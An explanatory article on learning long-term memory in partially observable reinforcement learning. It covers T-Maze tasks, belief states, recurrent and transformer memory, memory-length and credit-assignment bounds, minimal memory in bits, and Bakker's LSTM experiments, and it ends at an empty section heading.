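# Learning long-term memory in reinforcement learning: why recurrent networks and transformers struggle, and how to tell what they have learned

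## Background: acting on what can no longer be seen

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error to choose actions that earn reward. At each step the agent receives an observation from its environment and picks an action. The environment then returns a number, the reward, and the next observation. The agent's rule for picking actions is called its policy. Much of the classical theory assumes that the current observation shows everything relevant to the choice, as a chessboard nearly does. In many problems it doesn't. A robot in a building, for example, sees the corridor ahead but not the room it left a minute ago. The agent then has to carry information forward in memory, and usually it can learn what to remember only from the reward. Most current agents use a neural network for this, either a recurrent network or a transformer.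 These agents tend to manage over a handful of steps but often fail over hundreds, even when the network clearly has room for the information.

### A corridor with a sign at the start

The standard small example is the T-Maze, which *Reinforcement Learning with Long Short-Term Memory* (Bakker, 2001) used to test whether a recurrent network could bridge long delays. The agent starts at one end of a corridor, where a "road sign" shows whether the goal lies north or south. It walks east to a junction, where it must turn north or south. The observations are three-digit codes: 011 or 110 at the start, depending on the goal, 101 everywhere in the corridor, and 010 at the junction. The reward is 4 for the correct turn and −0.1 for the wrong one, and either turn ends the episode. Standing still also gives a reward of −0.1. The goal's side is random in each episode.

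The observation at the junction doesn't show which way to turn, so an agent that uses only the current observation has to guess, and it earns (4 − 0.1)/2 = 1.95 on average for the turn. The sign is the cue, and the gap is the number of steps between the cue and the decision that depends on it. If the agent walks straight to the junction, the gap equals the length of the corridor, N.

Researchers formalise such problems as partially observable Markov decision processes, or POMDPs. The usual reference is *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains* (Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra, 1998), which applied techniques from operations research to them. A POMDP has a set of true states $s$, a set of actions $a$, transition probabilities $P(s' \mid s, a)$, a reward function $R(s,a)$, and an observation function $O(o \mid s)$ that gives the probability of each observation in each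 state. The agent never sees $s$ directly. The latent state is the part of $s$ that the current observation does not show. In the T-Maze corridor, this is the side the goal is on and, since all cells look alike, the agent's position along the corridor.

Under partial observability, the current observation and action are not enough to predict the next observation and reward, and earlier observations and actions improve the prediction. Tao, Guo and colleagues (2025) formalize this in *Benchmarking Partial Observability in Reinforcement Learning with a Suite of Memory-Improvable Domains*. The policy therefore has to depend on the history $H_t = (o_1, a_1, \ldots, a_{t-1}, o_t)$, which grows at every step.

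### Belief, and the shorter summary an agent can learn

If the agent knew the transition and observation probabilities, it could compress the history without losing anything useful. The compressed form is the belief $b_t$, the probability of each latent state given the history. Bayes' rule updates it one step at a time:

$$b_t(s) \;\propto\; O(o_t \mid s) \sum_{s'} P(s \mid s', a_{t-1})\, b_{t-1}(s').$$

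The sum moves the old belief forward through the dynamics, and the factor in front reweights it by how well each state explains the new observation. In the T-Maze, the belief about the goal begins at one half for each side. The sign moves it to 1 and 0. After that, every corridor observation is equally probable under both goals, so the reweighting does nothing and the belief stays where it is until the junction. (Had the sign been right only 90% of the time, the belief would have moved to 0.9 and 0.1 and stayed there.)

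The belief $b_t$ is a sufficient statistic for optimal decisions, so a policy that sees only $b_t$ can do as well as one that sees the whole history. *Why Linear Recurrent Memory Works in Partially Observable Reinforcement Learning* (Zhao, Eberhard and colleagues, 2026) builds on this result. In practice, though, an agent that learns from scratch doesn't know the probabilities in the formula. Even when they are known, Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, calls computing the belief and the policy that goes with it "wildly intractable" in general. The belief can also hold more than the agent needs. An agent that counts its steps in the T-Maze can know exactly where in the corridor it is, but the best policy doesn't use this information, since it just goes east until it sees 010.

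Agents instead learn a memory function, which maps the history to a memory state $h_t$, stored as a fixed-size vector or in some other form. A recurrent memory function computes the new state from the old one and the latest input, $h_t = f(h_{t-1}, o_t)$, often with the previous action as a further input. A second part of the network, the readout, turns $h_t$ into action values or action probabilities. In the T-Maze, the memory function only needs to copy the sign when it is visible and otherwise leave the state unchanged. This rule requires one bit of memory and works for a corridor of any length.

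A cruder option is to keep the last $k$ observations and treat them as the state. Practitioners do this with video games, where a few stacked frames show how fast things move. In a corridor of 70 cells, the agent would need to keep 71 observations to include the sign.

### How networks compute a memory state

The plainest recurrent network, from which *Massive Redundancy in Gradient Transport Enables Sparse Online Learning* (2026) also starts, is

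$$h_t = \tanh(W h_{t-1} + U o_t + b), \qquad y_t = W_{\text{out}} h_t + b_{\text{out}},$$

where $W$, $U$ and $W_{\text{out}}$ are weight matrices and the hyperbolic tangent squashes every entry into the range from −1 to 1. The second equation is a linear readout. At each step this network multiplies its whole state by $W$ and squashes it again, so holding a value still requires weights that happen to map that value back to itself.

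Gated networks make holding still the easy case. The gated recurrent unit, or GRU, computes two gates, each a vector of numbers between 0 and 1. In the notation of Wang, He and Jin (2026), in *Does Learning Recurrent Networks Matter in Partially Observable RL?*, with the gates written out:

$$z_t = \sigma(W_z o_t + U_z h_{t-1} + b_z), \qquad r_t = \sigma(W_r o_t + U_r h_{t-1} + b_r),$$
$$\tilde h_t = \tanh(W o_t + U(r_t \odot h_{t-1}) + b), \qquad h_t = (1 - z_t) \odot h_{t-1} + z_t \odot \tilde h_t.$$

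Here $\sigma$ is the logistic function and $\odot$ multiplies entry by entry. The reset gate $r_t$ controls how much of the old state enters the candidate $\tilde h_t$, and the update gate $z_t$ controls how much of the candidate replaces the old state. A GRU can solve the T-Maze by setting $z_t$ near 1 at the sign and near 0 in the corridor. The corridor value has to be quite close to 0, since even $z_t = 0.01$ at each of 70 steps directly retains only $0.99^{70}$, or about 49%, of the original value.

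Bakker used the older long short-term memory network (LSTM), which keeps a separate cell state $c_t = f_t \odot c_{t-1} + i_t \odot g_t$. The forget gate $f_t$ scales the previous cell state $c_{t-1}$, the input gate $i_t$ scales the new content $g_t$, and an output gate controls how much of the cell state reaches the rest of the network.

Linear recurrences drop the squashing function from the state update altogether:

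$$h_t = \Lambda h_{t-1} + B o_t, \qquad \text{so that} \qquad h_t = \sum_{k=1}^{t} \Lambda^{t-k} B o_k \quad \text{if } h_0 = 0.$$

$\Lambda$ is usually a diagonal matrix of complex numbers. The magnitude of each entry determines how quickly that coordinate of the state decays, and its phase determines how fast the coordinate rotates. After 100 steps, a coordinate retains 37% of what the cue contributed if its entry has magnitude 0.99, and 90% if the magnitude is 0.999. Linear recurrences are attractive mostly for their speed, since a computer can process all the time steps in parallel during training. Some versions let $\Lambda$ depend on the current input, which restores part of what gates do.

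Transformers work differently. A transformer keeps a stretch of recent history, its context window, and looks things up in it with an operation called attention. From each item $i$ in the window the network computes a key $k_i$, which serves as an address, and a value $v_i$, which holds content. The current step produces a query $q_t$. The output is an average of the values, weighted by how well each key matches the query:

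$$c_t = \sum_{i=t-K+1}^{t} \alpha_{t,i}\, v_i, \qquad \alpha_{t,i} = \frac{\exp(q_t^\top k_i / \sqrt{d})}{\sum_{j=t-K+1}^{t} \exp(q_t^\top k_j / \sqrt{d})},$$

with $K$ the length of the window and $d$ the dimension of the keys. At the junction, a trained transformer can produce a query that matches the key of the sign and read off the answer. Nothing in the formula makes an old item fade. But the weights sum to 1, so the sign competes with everything else in the window. If all 71 items match equally well the sign gets 1/71 of the weight, and to get 90% its matching score has to exceed the others by about 6.4. An item that has dropped out of the window gets no weight at all. Ni, Eysenbach and colleagues (2023), in *When Do Transformers Shine in RL?*, draw the line here between the two families: a recurrent policy can in principle depend on the whole past, while a transformer policy has a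 limited context length.

### How reward changes the weights

The agent tries to maximise the return, $G_t = r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \cdots$, where the discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1 makes later rewards count for less. There are two main ways to turn rewards into weight updates.

Value learning fits a function $Q(h_t, a_t)$ that predicts the return from taking action $a_t$ and acting well afterwards. In Q-learning, the best-known version, the agent compares its prediction with the reward it got plus its own prediction for the next step, and moves the weights $w$ to shrink the difference:

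$$\delta_t = r_t + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(h_{t+1}, a') - Q(h_t, a_t), \qquad w \leftarrow w + \eta\, \delta_t \nabla_w Q(h_t, a_t),$$

where $\eta$ is a small step size. At the last step of an episode the middle term is zero.

Policy-gradient learning adjusts the action probabilities $\pi(a \mid h)$ directly. After an episode it makes the actions that the agent took more probable if the return was better than expected and less probable if it was worse:

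$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \eta\, (G_t - V(h_t))\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi(a_t \mid h_t).$$

The baseline $V(h_t)$ is a learned prediction of the return. Murphy notes that these updates are very noisy and that the baseline is used to reduce the noise. Methods that learn both $\pi$ and $V$ are called actor-critic methods.

The T-Maze shows why neither rule finds a memory easily. If a Q-learning agent's memory state at the junction is the same whichever sign it saw, its estimate for turning north settles near 1.95. When the goal is north, the turn earns a reward of 4 and the error is +2.05. When the goal is south, the reward is −0.1 and the error is −2.05. These errors push the weights up and down by equal amounts, so on average the weights don't change. The readout can begin to separate the two kinds of episode only if the memory state already differs a little between them, and only then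 do the errors at the junction provide any information about how the network should have treated the sign.

That information then has to travel back to the sign. The standard way to send it is backpropagation through time. *Reservoir Computing* (2025) credits Paul Werbos with popularising the method in 1990 and describes it as unfolding: stack identical copies of the recurrent network, one per time step, and the result is an ordinary feedforward network to which ordinary backpropagation applies. For a recurrent weight matrix $W$ this amounts to

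$$\frac{\mathrm{d}h_t}{\mathrm{d}W} = \sum_{j=1}^{t} \left( \prod_{i=j+1}^{t} \frac{\partial h_i}{\partial h_{i-1}} \right) \frac{\partial h_j}{\partial W},$$

as Elsayed, Pham and Mahmood (2026), in *Streaming Recurrent Memory*, derive it. Each term covers one past step. The last factor is the direct effect of the weights at step $j$, and the product carries that effect forward to step $t$. The term for the sign contains one factor for every step of the gap, and a long product of this kind tends to vanish or blow up. To save computation, many agents truncate the sum and keep only the most recent steps. If the truncation is shorter than the gap, the term for the sign is simply missing. Elsayed and colleagues point out that such an agent can still learn a long dependency indirectly, provided the state happens to preserve the cue anyway. In a transformer the error reaches the sign in one jump,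 through the attention weight.

### Three reasons a memory may be missing

When a trained agent behaves as if it had never seen the cue, there are three possible explanations, and each calls for a different remedy.

The network may be unable to represent the memory. A transformer with a window of 50 steps cannot solve a T-Maze of length 70, whatever its weights. Recurrent networks have subtler limits. The Bayes update of the belief is nonlinear, and Zhao and colleagues show that a linear recurrence cannot reproduce it in general. It can do so if and only if the environment's hidden state moves deterministically, for instance when the state stays fixed or the dynamics only permute the states. The goal in the T-Maze stays fixed for the whole episode, so this limit doesn't apply there.

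Training can also fail to find a memory that the network is able to represent. Bakker wrote in 2001 that recurrent networks can in principle keep just the relevant information for any length of time, but are hard to train to do so. The cleanest evidence comes from changing the training while keeping the network the same. In *Minimal Recurrent Behavioral Memory for Imitation under Partial Observability*, Li, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained agents to imitate an expert on simulated manipulation tasks, which is easier than learning from reward. In their hardest image-based condition, none of eight training runs acquired the memory that the task needed. When they added a training signal about the expert's future behaviour, six of eight did, with the same kind of memory. Wang and colleagues froze recurrent networks at their random initial weights, trained only the other parts of the agent, and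 still got recall over hundreds of steps. This makes it hard to blame a failure to remember on the network's capacity, at least on tasks like theirs.

The remaining possibility is that the task does not reward the memory, because hidden information is not always useful. In one of Li and colleagues' tasks, a robot arm handles an object with one of up to 512 hidden masses. The mass alters how the arm moves but never which action the expert takes, so the agent needs zero bits of memory about it while grasping, and the trained agents stored almost nothing about it. This problem can be hard to see in benchmarks. Tao and colleagues found simulated walking tasks in which recurrent agents with part of the state hidden outscored memoryless agents that saw all of it. Something other than missing information was limiting the scores, so a gain from using a recurrent network on such a task provides little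 evidence about memory.

The final score can't separate these cases, since an agent stuck at the level of the best memoryless policy gets the same score in all of them. A sensible first check is to give the agent the missing information, for example by showing the sign again at the junction. If the score goes up, the task does reward memory. One can then train the same network with direct supervision to report the cue after the gap. Success would mean that the network can hold the cue but has trouble learning to do so from reward. Failure is harder to interpret, because supervised training can also miss a solution that exists. In that case, only an argument from the equations, or a set of weights built by hand, can settle whether the network could have held the cue.

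## Working out what a task requires the agent to remember

To judge whether a network has learned to remember the right information, we first need to know what information the task requires. This is easy to see in the T-Maze, but not in many other tasks. We have to work out both how far back the agent must look and how much it must remember. One can be large while the other is small. An agent may need a single bit from a thousand steps ago, or the order of fifty cards it has only just seen.

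### How far back

Ni and colleagues define four memory lengths. Each is the smallest number of recent steps that serves some purpose as well as the full history. The notation $H_t^n$ means the last $n$ observations and the actions between them.

- The reward memory length $m_{\text{reward}}$ is the smallest $n$ for which $\mathbb{E}[r_t \mid H_t^n, a_t] = \mathbb{E}[r_t \mid H_t, a_t]$ for every history and action.
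- The transition memory length $m_{\text{trans}}$ is the smallest $n$ for which $H_t^n$ and $a_t$ give the same probabilities for the next observation as $H_t$ and $a_t$ do.
- The policy memory length $l_{\text{policy}}(\pi)$ is the smallest $n$ for which the policy's action probabilities depend only on $H_t^n$, even if the policy receives more than that.
- The value memory length $l_{\text{value}}(\pi)$ is the smallest $n$ for which $H_t^n$ predicts the policy's return after each action as well as $H_t$ does.

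The reward and transition lengths are properties of the task, and one can often read them off its rules. What one usually wants is the policy length of an optimal policy, which is harder to get because it requires knowing that policy. Ni and colleagues prove a bound that connects them. For an optimal policy $\pi^*$ whose policy memory length is as short as possible,

$$l_{\text{policy}}(\pi^*) \;\le\; l_{\text{value}}(\pi^*) \;\le\; \max(m_{\text{reward}},\, m_{\text{trans}}).$$

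For the left-hand inequality, suppose that $\pi^*$ needed more steps than its value function. A policy that always takes the action with the highest value would need only as many steps as the value function, and it would do at least as well as $\pi^*$. It would therefore be an optimal policy with a shorter memory than $\pi^*$, which contradicts the assumption that $\pi^*$ has the shortest memory of any optimal policy.

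For the right-hand inequality, write the return as the reward now plus the later rewards, averaged over what might happen in between. Calculating this average takes the expected rewards, the probabilities of the next observations and the policy's own later actions. The policy's next action comes one step later and uses one new observation, so it reaches at most $l_{\text{policy}} - 1$ steps into the history that exists now. This gives

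$$l_{\text{value}}(\pi^*) \le \max(m_{\text{reward}},\, m_{\text{trans}},\, l_{\text{policy}}(\pi^*) - 1).$$

Since $l_{\text{policy}} \le l_{\text{value}}$, the policy length is also at most the largest of these three numbers. One of them, $l_{\text{policy}} - 1$, is smaller than the policy length, so the policy length must be at most the larger of the other two, $\max(m_{\text{reward}}, m_{\text{trans}})$. The same bound then holds for the value length.

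Ni and colleagues designed a version of the T-Maze, the Passive T-Maze, to make these lengths easy to control. An episode lasts $T$ steps. The agent sees the goal's side at the start, walks $T-1$ steps to the junction and turns. It loses $1/(T-1)$ at every step where it has fallen behind schedule, and gains 1 if it ends at the goal. The best possible return is 1 and the memoryless baseline, the score of the best agent that uses only the current observation, is 0.5. The last reward depends on the first observation, so the reward memory length is $T$, and so is the policy memory length. (The gap is $T-1$. The memory length is one more because it counts the sign itself.)

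### How long before a good action pays

Remembering the sign is one problem. Finding out which actions were good is another, and it can be just as slow. Let $G_n^\pi(H_t, a)$ be the expected sum of the next $n$ rewards, discounted as usual, if the agent takes action $a$ and then follows $\pi$. Let $A^*$ be the set of actions with the highest value after $H_t$. The credit assignment length is

$$c(H_t; \pi) = \min\{\, n : \text{some } a^* \in A^* \text{ has } G_n^\pi(H_t, a^*) > G_n^\pi(H_t, a') \text{ for all } a' \notin A^* \,\}.$$

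The credit assignment length is the number of rewards one has to add up before a best action has a higher total than any worse action. For a policy, Ni and colleagues take the longest such length over the histories that the policy visits. For a task, they take the smallest value over all optimal policies.

In the Passive T-Maze, the credit assignment length is 1. The agent is penalized immediately for a wrong move in the corridor, and its turn at the end immediately determines the final reward. The task therefore tests memory with almost no credit assignment problem.

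The Active T-Maze moves the sign one step to the left of the start, so the agent has to step away from the goal to read it. Stepping left earns no reward by itself, and an agent that skips the sign is not penalized until the end, when it can only guess which way to turn. The first move therefore doesn't affect the sum of rewards until the last of the $T$ rewards, which makes the credit assignment length $T$. Ni and colleagues also give the memory length as $T$, although strictly the turn depends on the last $T-1$ observations, because the sign is now the second observation. The difference between the two mazes matters because their transformer agents handled long memory lengths far better than long credit assignment lengths.

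Bakker's original maze isolates memory less well than the Passive T-Maze. According to Ni and colleagues, it has no penalty for walking back west, which brings its credit assignment length closer to $T$. An agent could therefore fail there for reasons other than poor memory.

The bound can also be very loose. Repeat First, a task in the POPGym suite of partially observable problems, rewards the agent at each step if its action repeats the first observation of the episode. The reward memory length is therefore $T$, which can be 831 steps. But an agent that answered correctly on the previous step can give the same answer again. Two steps of history include the previous action, so the policy memory length is 2, and a transformer with a context window of two steps could in principle get a perfect score. This works only if the previous action was right, so after one random exploratory action the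 agent no longer has the information it needs.

Ni and colleagues worked out the lengths for many existing tasks by hand. A few of them show how freely the lengths vary:

| Task | Longest horizon $T$ | Policy memory length | Bound from the theorem | Credit assignment length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passive T-Maze | 1500 | $T$ | $T$ | 1 |
| Active T-Maze | 500 | $T$ | $T$ | $T$ |
| Repeat First | 831 | 2 | $T$ | 1 |
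| MiniGrid-Memory, 17 × 17 | 1445 | at most 51 | $T$ | at most 51 |
| Key-to-Door | 530 | short | $T$ | $T$ |
| Umbrella Length | 100 | 1 | 1 | $T$ |

In Key-to-Door, the agent picks up a key early on, collects apples for a while and then goes to a door. The final reward depends on whether it took the key, but by then the agent should go to the door either way, so it has little reason to remember. In MiniGrid-Memory, the agent may have 1,445 steps, but a good agent can walk the whole maze and finish in 51. A small bound therefore guarantees that a short memory is enough, but a large bound doesn't show that the task needs a long one, so one has to look more closely at what the best policy does.

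There is little choice but to work out the bound by hand. Ni and colleagues estimate that computing it by brute force takes time exponential in $T$, and they leave a general program for it as an open problem.

Ni and colleagues also point out that memory length doesn't measure how many bits the agent has to remember or how robust its memory has to be to noise. In POPGym's Autoencode task, the agent sees a sequence of cards and then has to reproduce it in reverse order. The task's memory length is $T$, the same as the Passive T-Maze's, but the agent has to remember the whole sequence of cards, whereas the maze requires only one bit. They also list two other T-Mazes that differ only in that one adds random noise to the observations. Both have a memory length of $T$ and a credit assignment length of 1, even though the sign is harder for a network to pick out in the noisy one.

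### Summaries that predict reward

As for how much the agent should keep, the belief is always enough, but it can hold more than the agent needs.

Subramanian, Sinha and colleagues (2020), in *Approximate information state for approximate planning and reinforcement learning*, define a broader class of summaries. An information state is any function $z_t$ of the history with two properties. It predicts the expected reward as well as the history does, and it predicts its own next value as well as the history does:

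$$\mathbb{E}[r_t \mid H_t, a_t] = \mathbb{E}[r_t \mid z_t, a_t], \qquad P(z_{t+1} \mid H_t, a_t) = P(z_{t+1} \mid z_t, a_t).$$

The belief satisfies both conditions, as do simpler summaries for some kinds of problem. The condition on the right holds whenever $z_t$ updates recursively and predicts the next observation, so one can check those two properties instead.

The reason to want these properties is that $z_t$ can then play the part of a fully observed state. As Sinha and Mahajan (2024), in *Agent-state based policies in POMDPs*, set out, one solves

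$$Q(z,a) = r(z,a) + \gamma \sum_{z'} P(z' \mid z, a)\, \max_{a'} Q(z', a')$$

and the resulting policy is as good as any policy that uses the full history. They point out that a fixed window of recent observations is generally not an information state. In the T-Maze, for example, a window too short to include the sign can't predict the reward for the turn as well as the full history does.

An information state is enough for acting well, but it can contain more than the agent needs. In the T-Maze, the best policy uses only the sign and the current observation. These don't form an information state, because predicting when the junction will appear also requires knowing the agent's position. In a corridor of 70 cells, tracking position as well as the sign means distinguishing about 140 combinations, while the best policy only requires the agent to remember which of the two signs it saw.

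Conversely, a state may predict future observations and still drop distinctions that affect reward, as Kim (2026) notes in *Latent State Design for World Models Under Sufficiency Constraints*. The T-Maze is an extreme case, because the episode ends with the turn and the sign therefore affects no later observation. A memory state could predict every later observation perfectly by tracking the position and forgetting the sign, even though the sign is the one thing the agent needs to remember.

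Learned summaries won't satisfy the two conditions exactly, so Subramanian and colleagues also define an approximate information state. In the notation of *Sub-optimality bounds for certainty equivalent policies in partially observed systems* (2026), an $(\varepsilon, \delta)$-approximate information state predicts the expected reward at step $t$ to within $\varepsilon_t$, and its own next value to within a distance $\delta_t$, for every history and action. Subramanian and colleagues prove that a policy computed from such a summary loses only a bounded amount of return. An agent can learn the summary from data without knowing the environment's probabilities.

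Small errors guarantee a small loss, but large errors don't always cause a large one. In the T-Maze, forgetting the sign produces a reward error of 2.05 at the junction, and the agent loses exactly that much by guessing. If it remembers the sign but forgets its position, it might treat each of 70 cells as equally likely to be the last one before the junction. At the actual last cell, it will then predict that the junction comes next with probability 1/70, when the true probability is 1. This error is close to the largest possible, but the agent loses nothing because it was going to walk east anyway.

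### The least a recurrent memory can hold

To find the minimum memory an agent needs, one has to start from the behaviour that the memory must support. Li and colleagues start from a specified expert, a fixed policy that the agent must reproduce exactly. In a reinforcement learning task, the expert can be an optimal policy.

They measure memory in bits, using conditional entropy. The conditional entropy $\mathbb{H}[X \mid o_t]$ is the average number of bits needed to specify $X$ to someone who can already see $o_t$. If $X$ has $k$ equally likely values and $o_t$ gives no information about them, this is $\log_2 k$.

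Two states belong to the same behavioural class if they produce the same observation and the expert has the same action probabilities in both. Li and colleagues call the set of these classes the behavioural quotient. To act like the expert at step $t$ alone, an agent needs $\mathbb{H}[B_t \mid o_t]$ bits beyond the observation $o_t$, where $B_t$ is the class at that step. If a hidden variable has 512 equally likely values but the expert treats them as four equal groups, identifying the value takes 9 bits and acting correctly takes 2.

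This count is too low for a recurrent agent because it covers only what the agent needs right now. Li and colleagues give the example of a robot arm that sees two cues at the start, one for the side from which to grasp an object and one for the slot to put it in. The arm then has to wait, and during the wait the expert acts the same way whatever the cues were, so $\mathbb{H}[B_t \mid o_t] = 0$. But an agent that kept no memory of the cues during the wait would later have to guess both the side and the slot.

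Li and colleagues therefore compare histories by what they will require later. They call two histories compatible if a single memory state could serve for both, and define this backwards from the end of the episode:

1. At the last step, two histories are compatible if they end in the same observation and call for the same expert behaviour.
2. At an earlier step, they must meet the same condition and also stay compatible after every next action and observation that could follow both of them.

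The phrase "could follow both" is important. If the next observation will tell the two histories apart anyway, the memory doesn't have to.

Suppose that compatibility is transitive: whenever $H$ is compatible with $H'$ and $H'$ with $H''$, $H$ is also compatible with $H''$. The histories at each step then fall into separate classes. Let $\Gamma_t$ be the class at step $t$. Li and colleagues consider discrete memory states that update deterministically from the previous memory state, the last action and the new observation, with nothing else carried over between steps. For these, they prove that

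$$\min \mathbb{H}[h_t \mid o_t] \;=\; \mathbb{H}[\Gamma_t \mid o_t] \;\ge\; \mathbb{H}[B_t \mid o_t],$$

where the minimum is over all memory functions that let the agent reproduce the expert at every step of the episode.

The first half of the proof gives a lower bound on memory. Suppose a memory function lets the agent match the expert, and two histories end in the same observation and the same memory state. The agent behaves identically after both, so the expert must as well. If the same action and observation then follow both histories, the memory state updates in the same way, so the extended histories also share a memory state. By induction backward from the last step, the two histories are compatible. The memory state and the observation therefore determine the class $\Gamma_t$, so the memory state must carry at least $\mathbb{H}[\Gamma_t \mid o_t]$ bits.

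The other half follows from using the class itself as the memory state. By the definition of compatibility, the next class depends only on the current class, the action and the new observation. So the agent can update the class recursively, and this single memory function reaches the minimum at every step. Any other memory function that works makes the same distinctions and stores an extra $\mathbb{H}[h_t \mid \Gamma_t, o_t]$ bits.

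### Two bits, then one, then none

The grasp-and-place task has four equally likely pairs of cues. Two histories with the same slot but different grasp sides can continue through the same wait to the grasp, where the expert acts differently, so they are incompatible throughout the wait. Two histories with different slots are also incompatible, because the expert acts differently at the placement. The agent therefore has to keep all four cases separate during the wait, which requires $\log_2 4 = 2$ bits, even though each decision is between only two options. After the grasp, histories that differ only in the grasp side become compatible, which leaves two classes and a requirement of 1 bit. After the placement, the requirement is 0.

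Now suppose that the robot will see the slot cue again just before it places the object. Before the cue reappears, two histories with different slots are compatible. Their observations will differ once it reappears, so no continuation follows both beyond that point, and they never reach a common situation that calls for different actions. In Li and colleagues' small test problem of this kind, the requirement is 1 bit before the grasp and 0 after it. Physics can also reveal the information again. In another of their tasks, the arm weighs an object, puts it down and later grasps it from a side that depends on its mass. The slot also depends on the mass, but when the arm lifts the object again, the arm sags by an amount that reveals the mass. The requirement therefore drops from 2 bits to 0 at the grasp, even though the arm has yet to place the object.

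However, the cue must be certain to reappear. If there is even a 1% chance that it won't, the same continuation without the cue can follow both histories, and the agent must remember the full bit for that case.

At the start of the T-Maze the sign is visible, so the agent doesn't need to remember it yet. In the corridor the expert always walks east, so $\mathbb{H}[B_t \mid o_t] = 0$. But a history with a north sign and one with a south sign can both lead to the same-looking junction, where the expert turns in a different direction for each. The two histories are therefore incompatible at every corridor step. Since the signs are equally likely, the agent must remember exactly 1 bit from the first step after the sign until the turn, however long the corridor is. Li and colleagues confirmed this with an exact solver for corridors of up to 80 cells. If the agent could see the sign again at the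 junction, the requirement would be 0 throughout.

The amount an agent must remember can also change without the agent making a decision. In the memory chain, a task from the bsuite benchmark collection, the agent sees $b$ random bits, waits, and then learns which one it has to report. Li and colleagues find that the agent must remember $b$ bits for the whole wait, however long, and 1 bit once it knows which one to report.

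The same method works when observations are noisy. Suppose that the T-Maze corridor has three signs, some distance apart, each right 90% of the time, and that the expert follows the majority. After one sign, the agent needs 1 bit. After two, it has to distinguish three cases: both north, both south, and a tie that the last sign will break. Their probabilities are 0.41, 0.41 and 0.18, which gives an entropy of 1.5 bits. After the third sign, the agent only has to remember which direction the majority indicated, so it needs 1 bit again.

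### When the assumptions fail

The minimum memory a task requires depends on the chosen expert, and two optimal experts can require different amounts. For example, in a T-Maze with a wide corridor, an expert might walk along the north wall when the goal is north and along the south wall otherwise. An agent that can see which wall it is next to can copy this expert without memory, because its position records where the goal is. Li and colleagues found a trained policy that did something similar, storing the slot in the pose of its arm.

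The theory also assumes that the history determines what the expert does. Suppose that the T-Maze sign is missing in 30% of episodes but the expert still knows where the goal is. No memory can reproduce this expert's behaviour, because the agent never observed the information. Li and colleagues instead aim for the expert's average behaviour given the history. A missing sign then becomes a third case, in which the agent turns either way with equal probability. The three cases have probabilities of 0.35, 0.35 and 0.30, so the memory requirement rises from 1 bit to 1.58 bits, the same increase that they report for a small test problem with this rate of loss. An agent that only has to maximise reward could treat a missing sign as a north sign, which does no worse than turning at random, and would need only 0.93 bits.

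The relation "can share a memory state" can also fail to be transitive. Suppose the T-Maze has a third sign, as likely as each of the other two, which leads to a junction of a different colour where the goal is always north. In the corridor, an agent that saw the third sign can share a memory state with either of the other cases, because the junction's colour will distinguish them later. But the north and south cases can't share one with each other. The histories therefore don't fall into natural classes, and one has to choose which of the other two the third case joins. Either way, the memory states have probabilities 2/3 and 1/3, so the requirement is 0.918 bits. Li and colleagues get the same number from a similar example with three histories.

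In general, the memory a task requires is the lowest entropy of any grouping of histories that meets two conditions. All the histories in a group must be compatible with each other, and when the same action and observation follow two histories in one group, the two longer histories must also share a group. An exact search for the best grouping is feasible only in small problems. For a version of the grasping task with 16 possible masses, Li and colleagues counted more than ten million candidate groupings at a single step.

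When the search is too large, we can still bound the requirement. It is at least $\mathbb{H}[B_t \mid o_t]$, the bits needed for the current action. It is at most the entropy of a stricter set of classes, which merge two histories only if exactly the same actions and observations can follow both. In the corridor of the T-Maze with three signs, these bounds are 0 and 1.58 bits. For a family of larger corridor tasks, Li and colleagues found tighter lower and upper bounds that were equal, which gave the exact requirement. If the agent may make some mistakes, only a lower bound is known.

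## Building a test that only memory can pass

Once we know what a task requires an agent to remember, we want a test on which the agent can score well only by remembering it. An agent's score in a T-Maze depends on memory, but also on whether the agent learns to walk to the junction, how it explores and which learning rule it uses. Researchers took nearly twenty years to separate these factors from memory.

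### Long gaps before reinforcement learning

Hochreiter and Schmidhuber introduced the LSTM in 1997, and the earliest tests trained it to predict sequences, without any reward. Nielsen (2006), in *Solving POMDP with Reinforcement Learning and Extended Long Short-Term Memory*, reports that it could bridge gaps of a thousand steps.

Nielsen also describes a classic test of this kind, the embedded Reber grammar. A random process writes a string of letters, and the network has to predict each letter from the ones before it. The second letter is either T or P, and the same letter appears again just before the end. There can be many other Ts and Ps in between, which the network must not confuse with the second letter. LSTMs learned this easily, while most other recurrent networks failed or nearly failed. But the average string has only 11.5 letters, so the average gap between the two matching letters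 is 8.5 steps.

In supervised tests like this one, the network gets the correct answer at every step, and the training data don't depend on what it does. A reinforcement learning agent produces its own data by acting. Nielsen points out that while the agent is still wandering around at first, the connection between the cue and the reward is in the data but much harder to find.

### Bakker's experiment

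Bakker used the T-Maze to find out whether LSTMs could bridge long gaps under these conditions, and compared three agents:

- an LSTM with 12 ordinary hidden units and 3 memory cells
- an Elman network, which is a plain recurrent network, with 16 hidden units and backpropagation through time
- a table of action values with one added memory bit, which the agent could switch on and off

In principle, all three can remember the sign for any length of time. All three learned with Advantage learning, a variant of Q-learning that enlarges the differences between the values of good and bad actions. Bakker trained each agent ten times at each of ten corridor lengths from 5 to 70. A run counted as a success if the agent turned the correct way in over 80% of episodes while it was still exploring. In practice, agents that met this threshold turned the correct way every time once they stopped exploring.

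The LSTM succeeded in all ten runs for corridors of up to 50 cells, and in gradually fewer runs as the corridors got longer. The Elman network and the table failed at much shorter lengths, and when they succeeded they took longer to learn. Bakker attributes the Elman network's failures to gradients that vanish over long gaps. The table did worst, probably because it doesn't compute how past events affected performance.

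In a noisy version of the maze, the corridor observation was a0b instead of 101, where a and b were random numbers between 0 and 1, redrawn at every step. The first and last digits also distinguish the two signs (011 and 110), so the agent had to learn to ignore those digits whenever the middle one was 0. The noise hardly affected either recurrent network, and the LSTM again handled the longest corridors.

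Bakker also tried a less artificial task, balancing a pole on a cart by pushing the cart left or right. The agent couldn't see how fast the cart and the pole were moving. In randomly chosen episodes, the effects of the two actions were swapped, and a signal showed this only during the first 50 steps. The only reward was −1 when the pole fell or the cart hit the end of the track. The Elman network never learned to balance the pole for more than those 50 steps. In two of ten runs, the LSTM learned to balance it indefinitely, whether or not the actions were swapped. In the other eight, it learned to balance the pole for hundreds or thousands of steps.

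Bakker concludes that the LSTM agents remembered the mode for all that time, but they may not have needed to. The same action moves the cart in opposite directions in the two modes, so an agent that remembers its last few actions can work out the mode again from how the cart responded.

### Same maze, different limits

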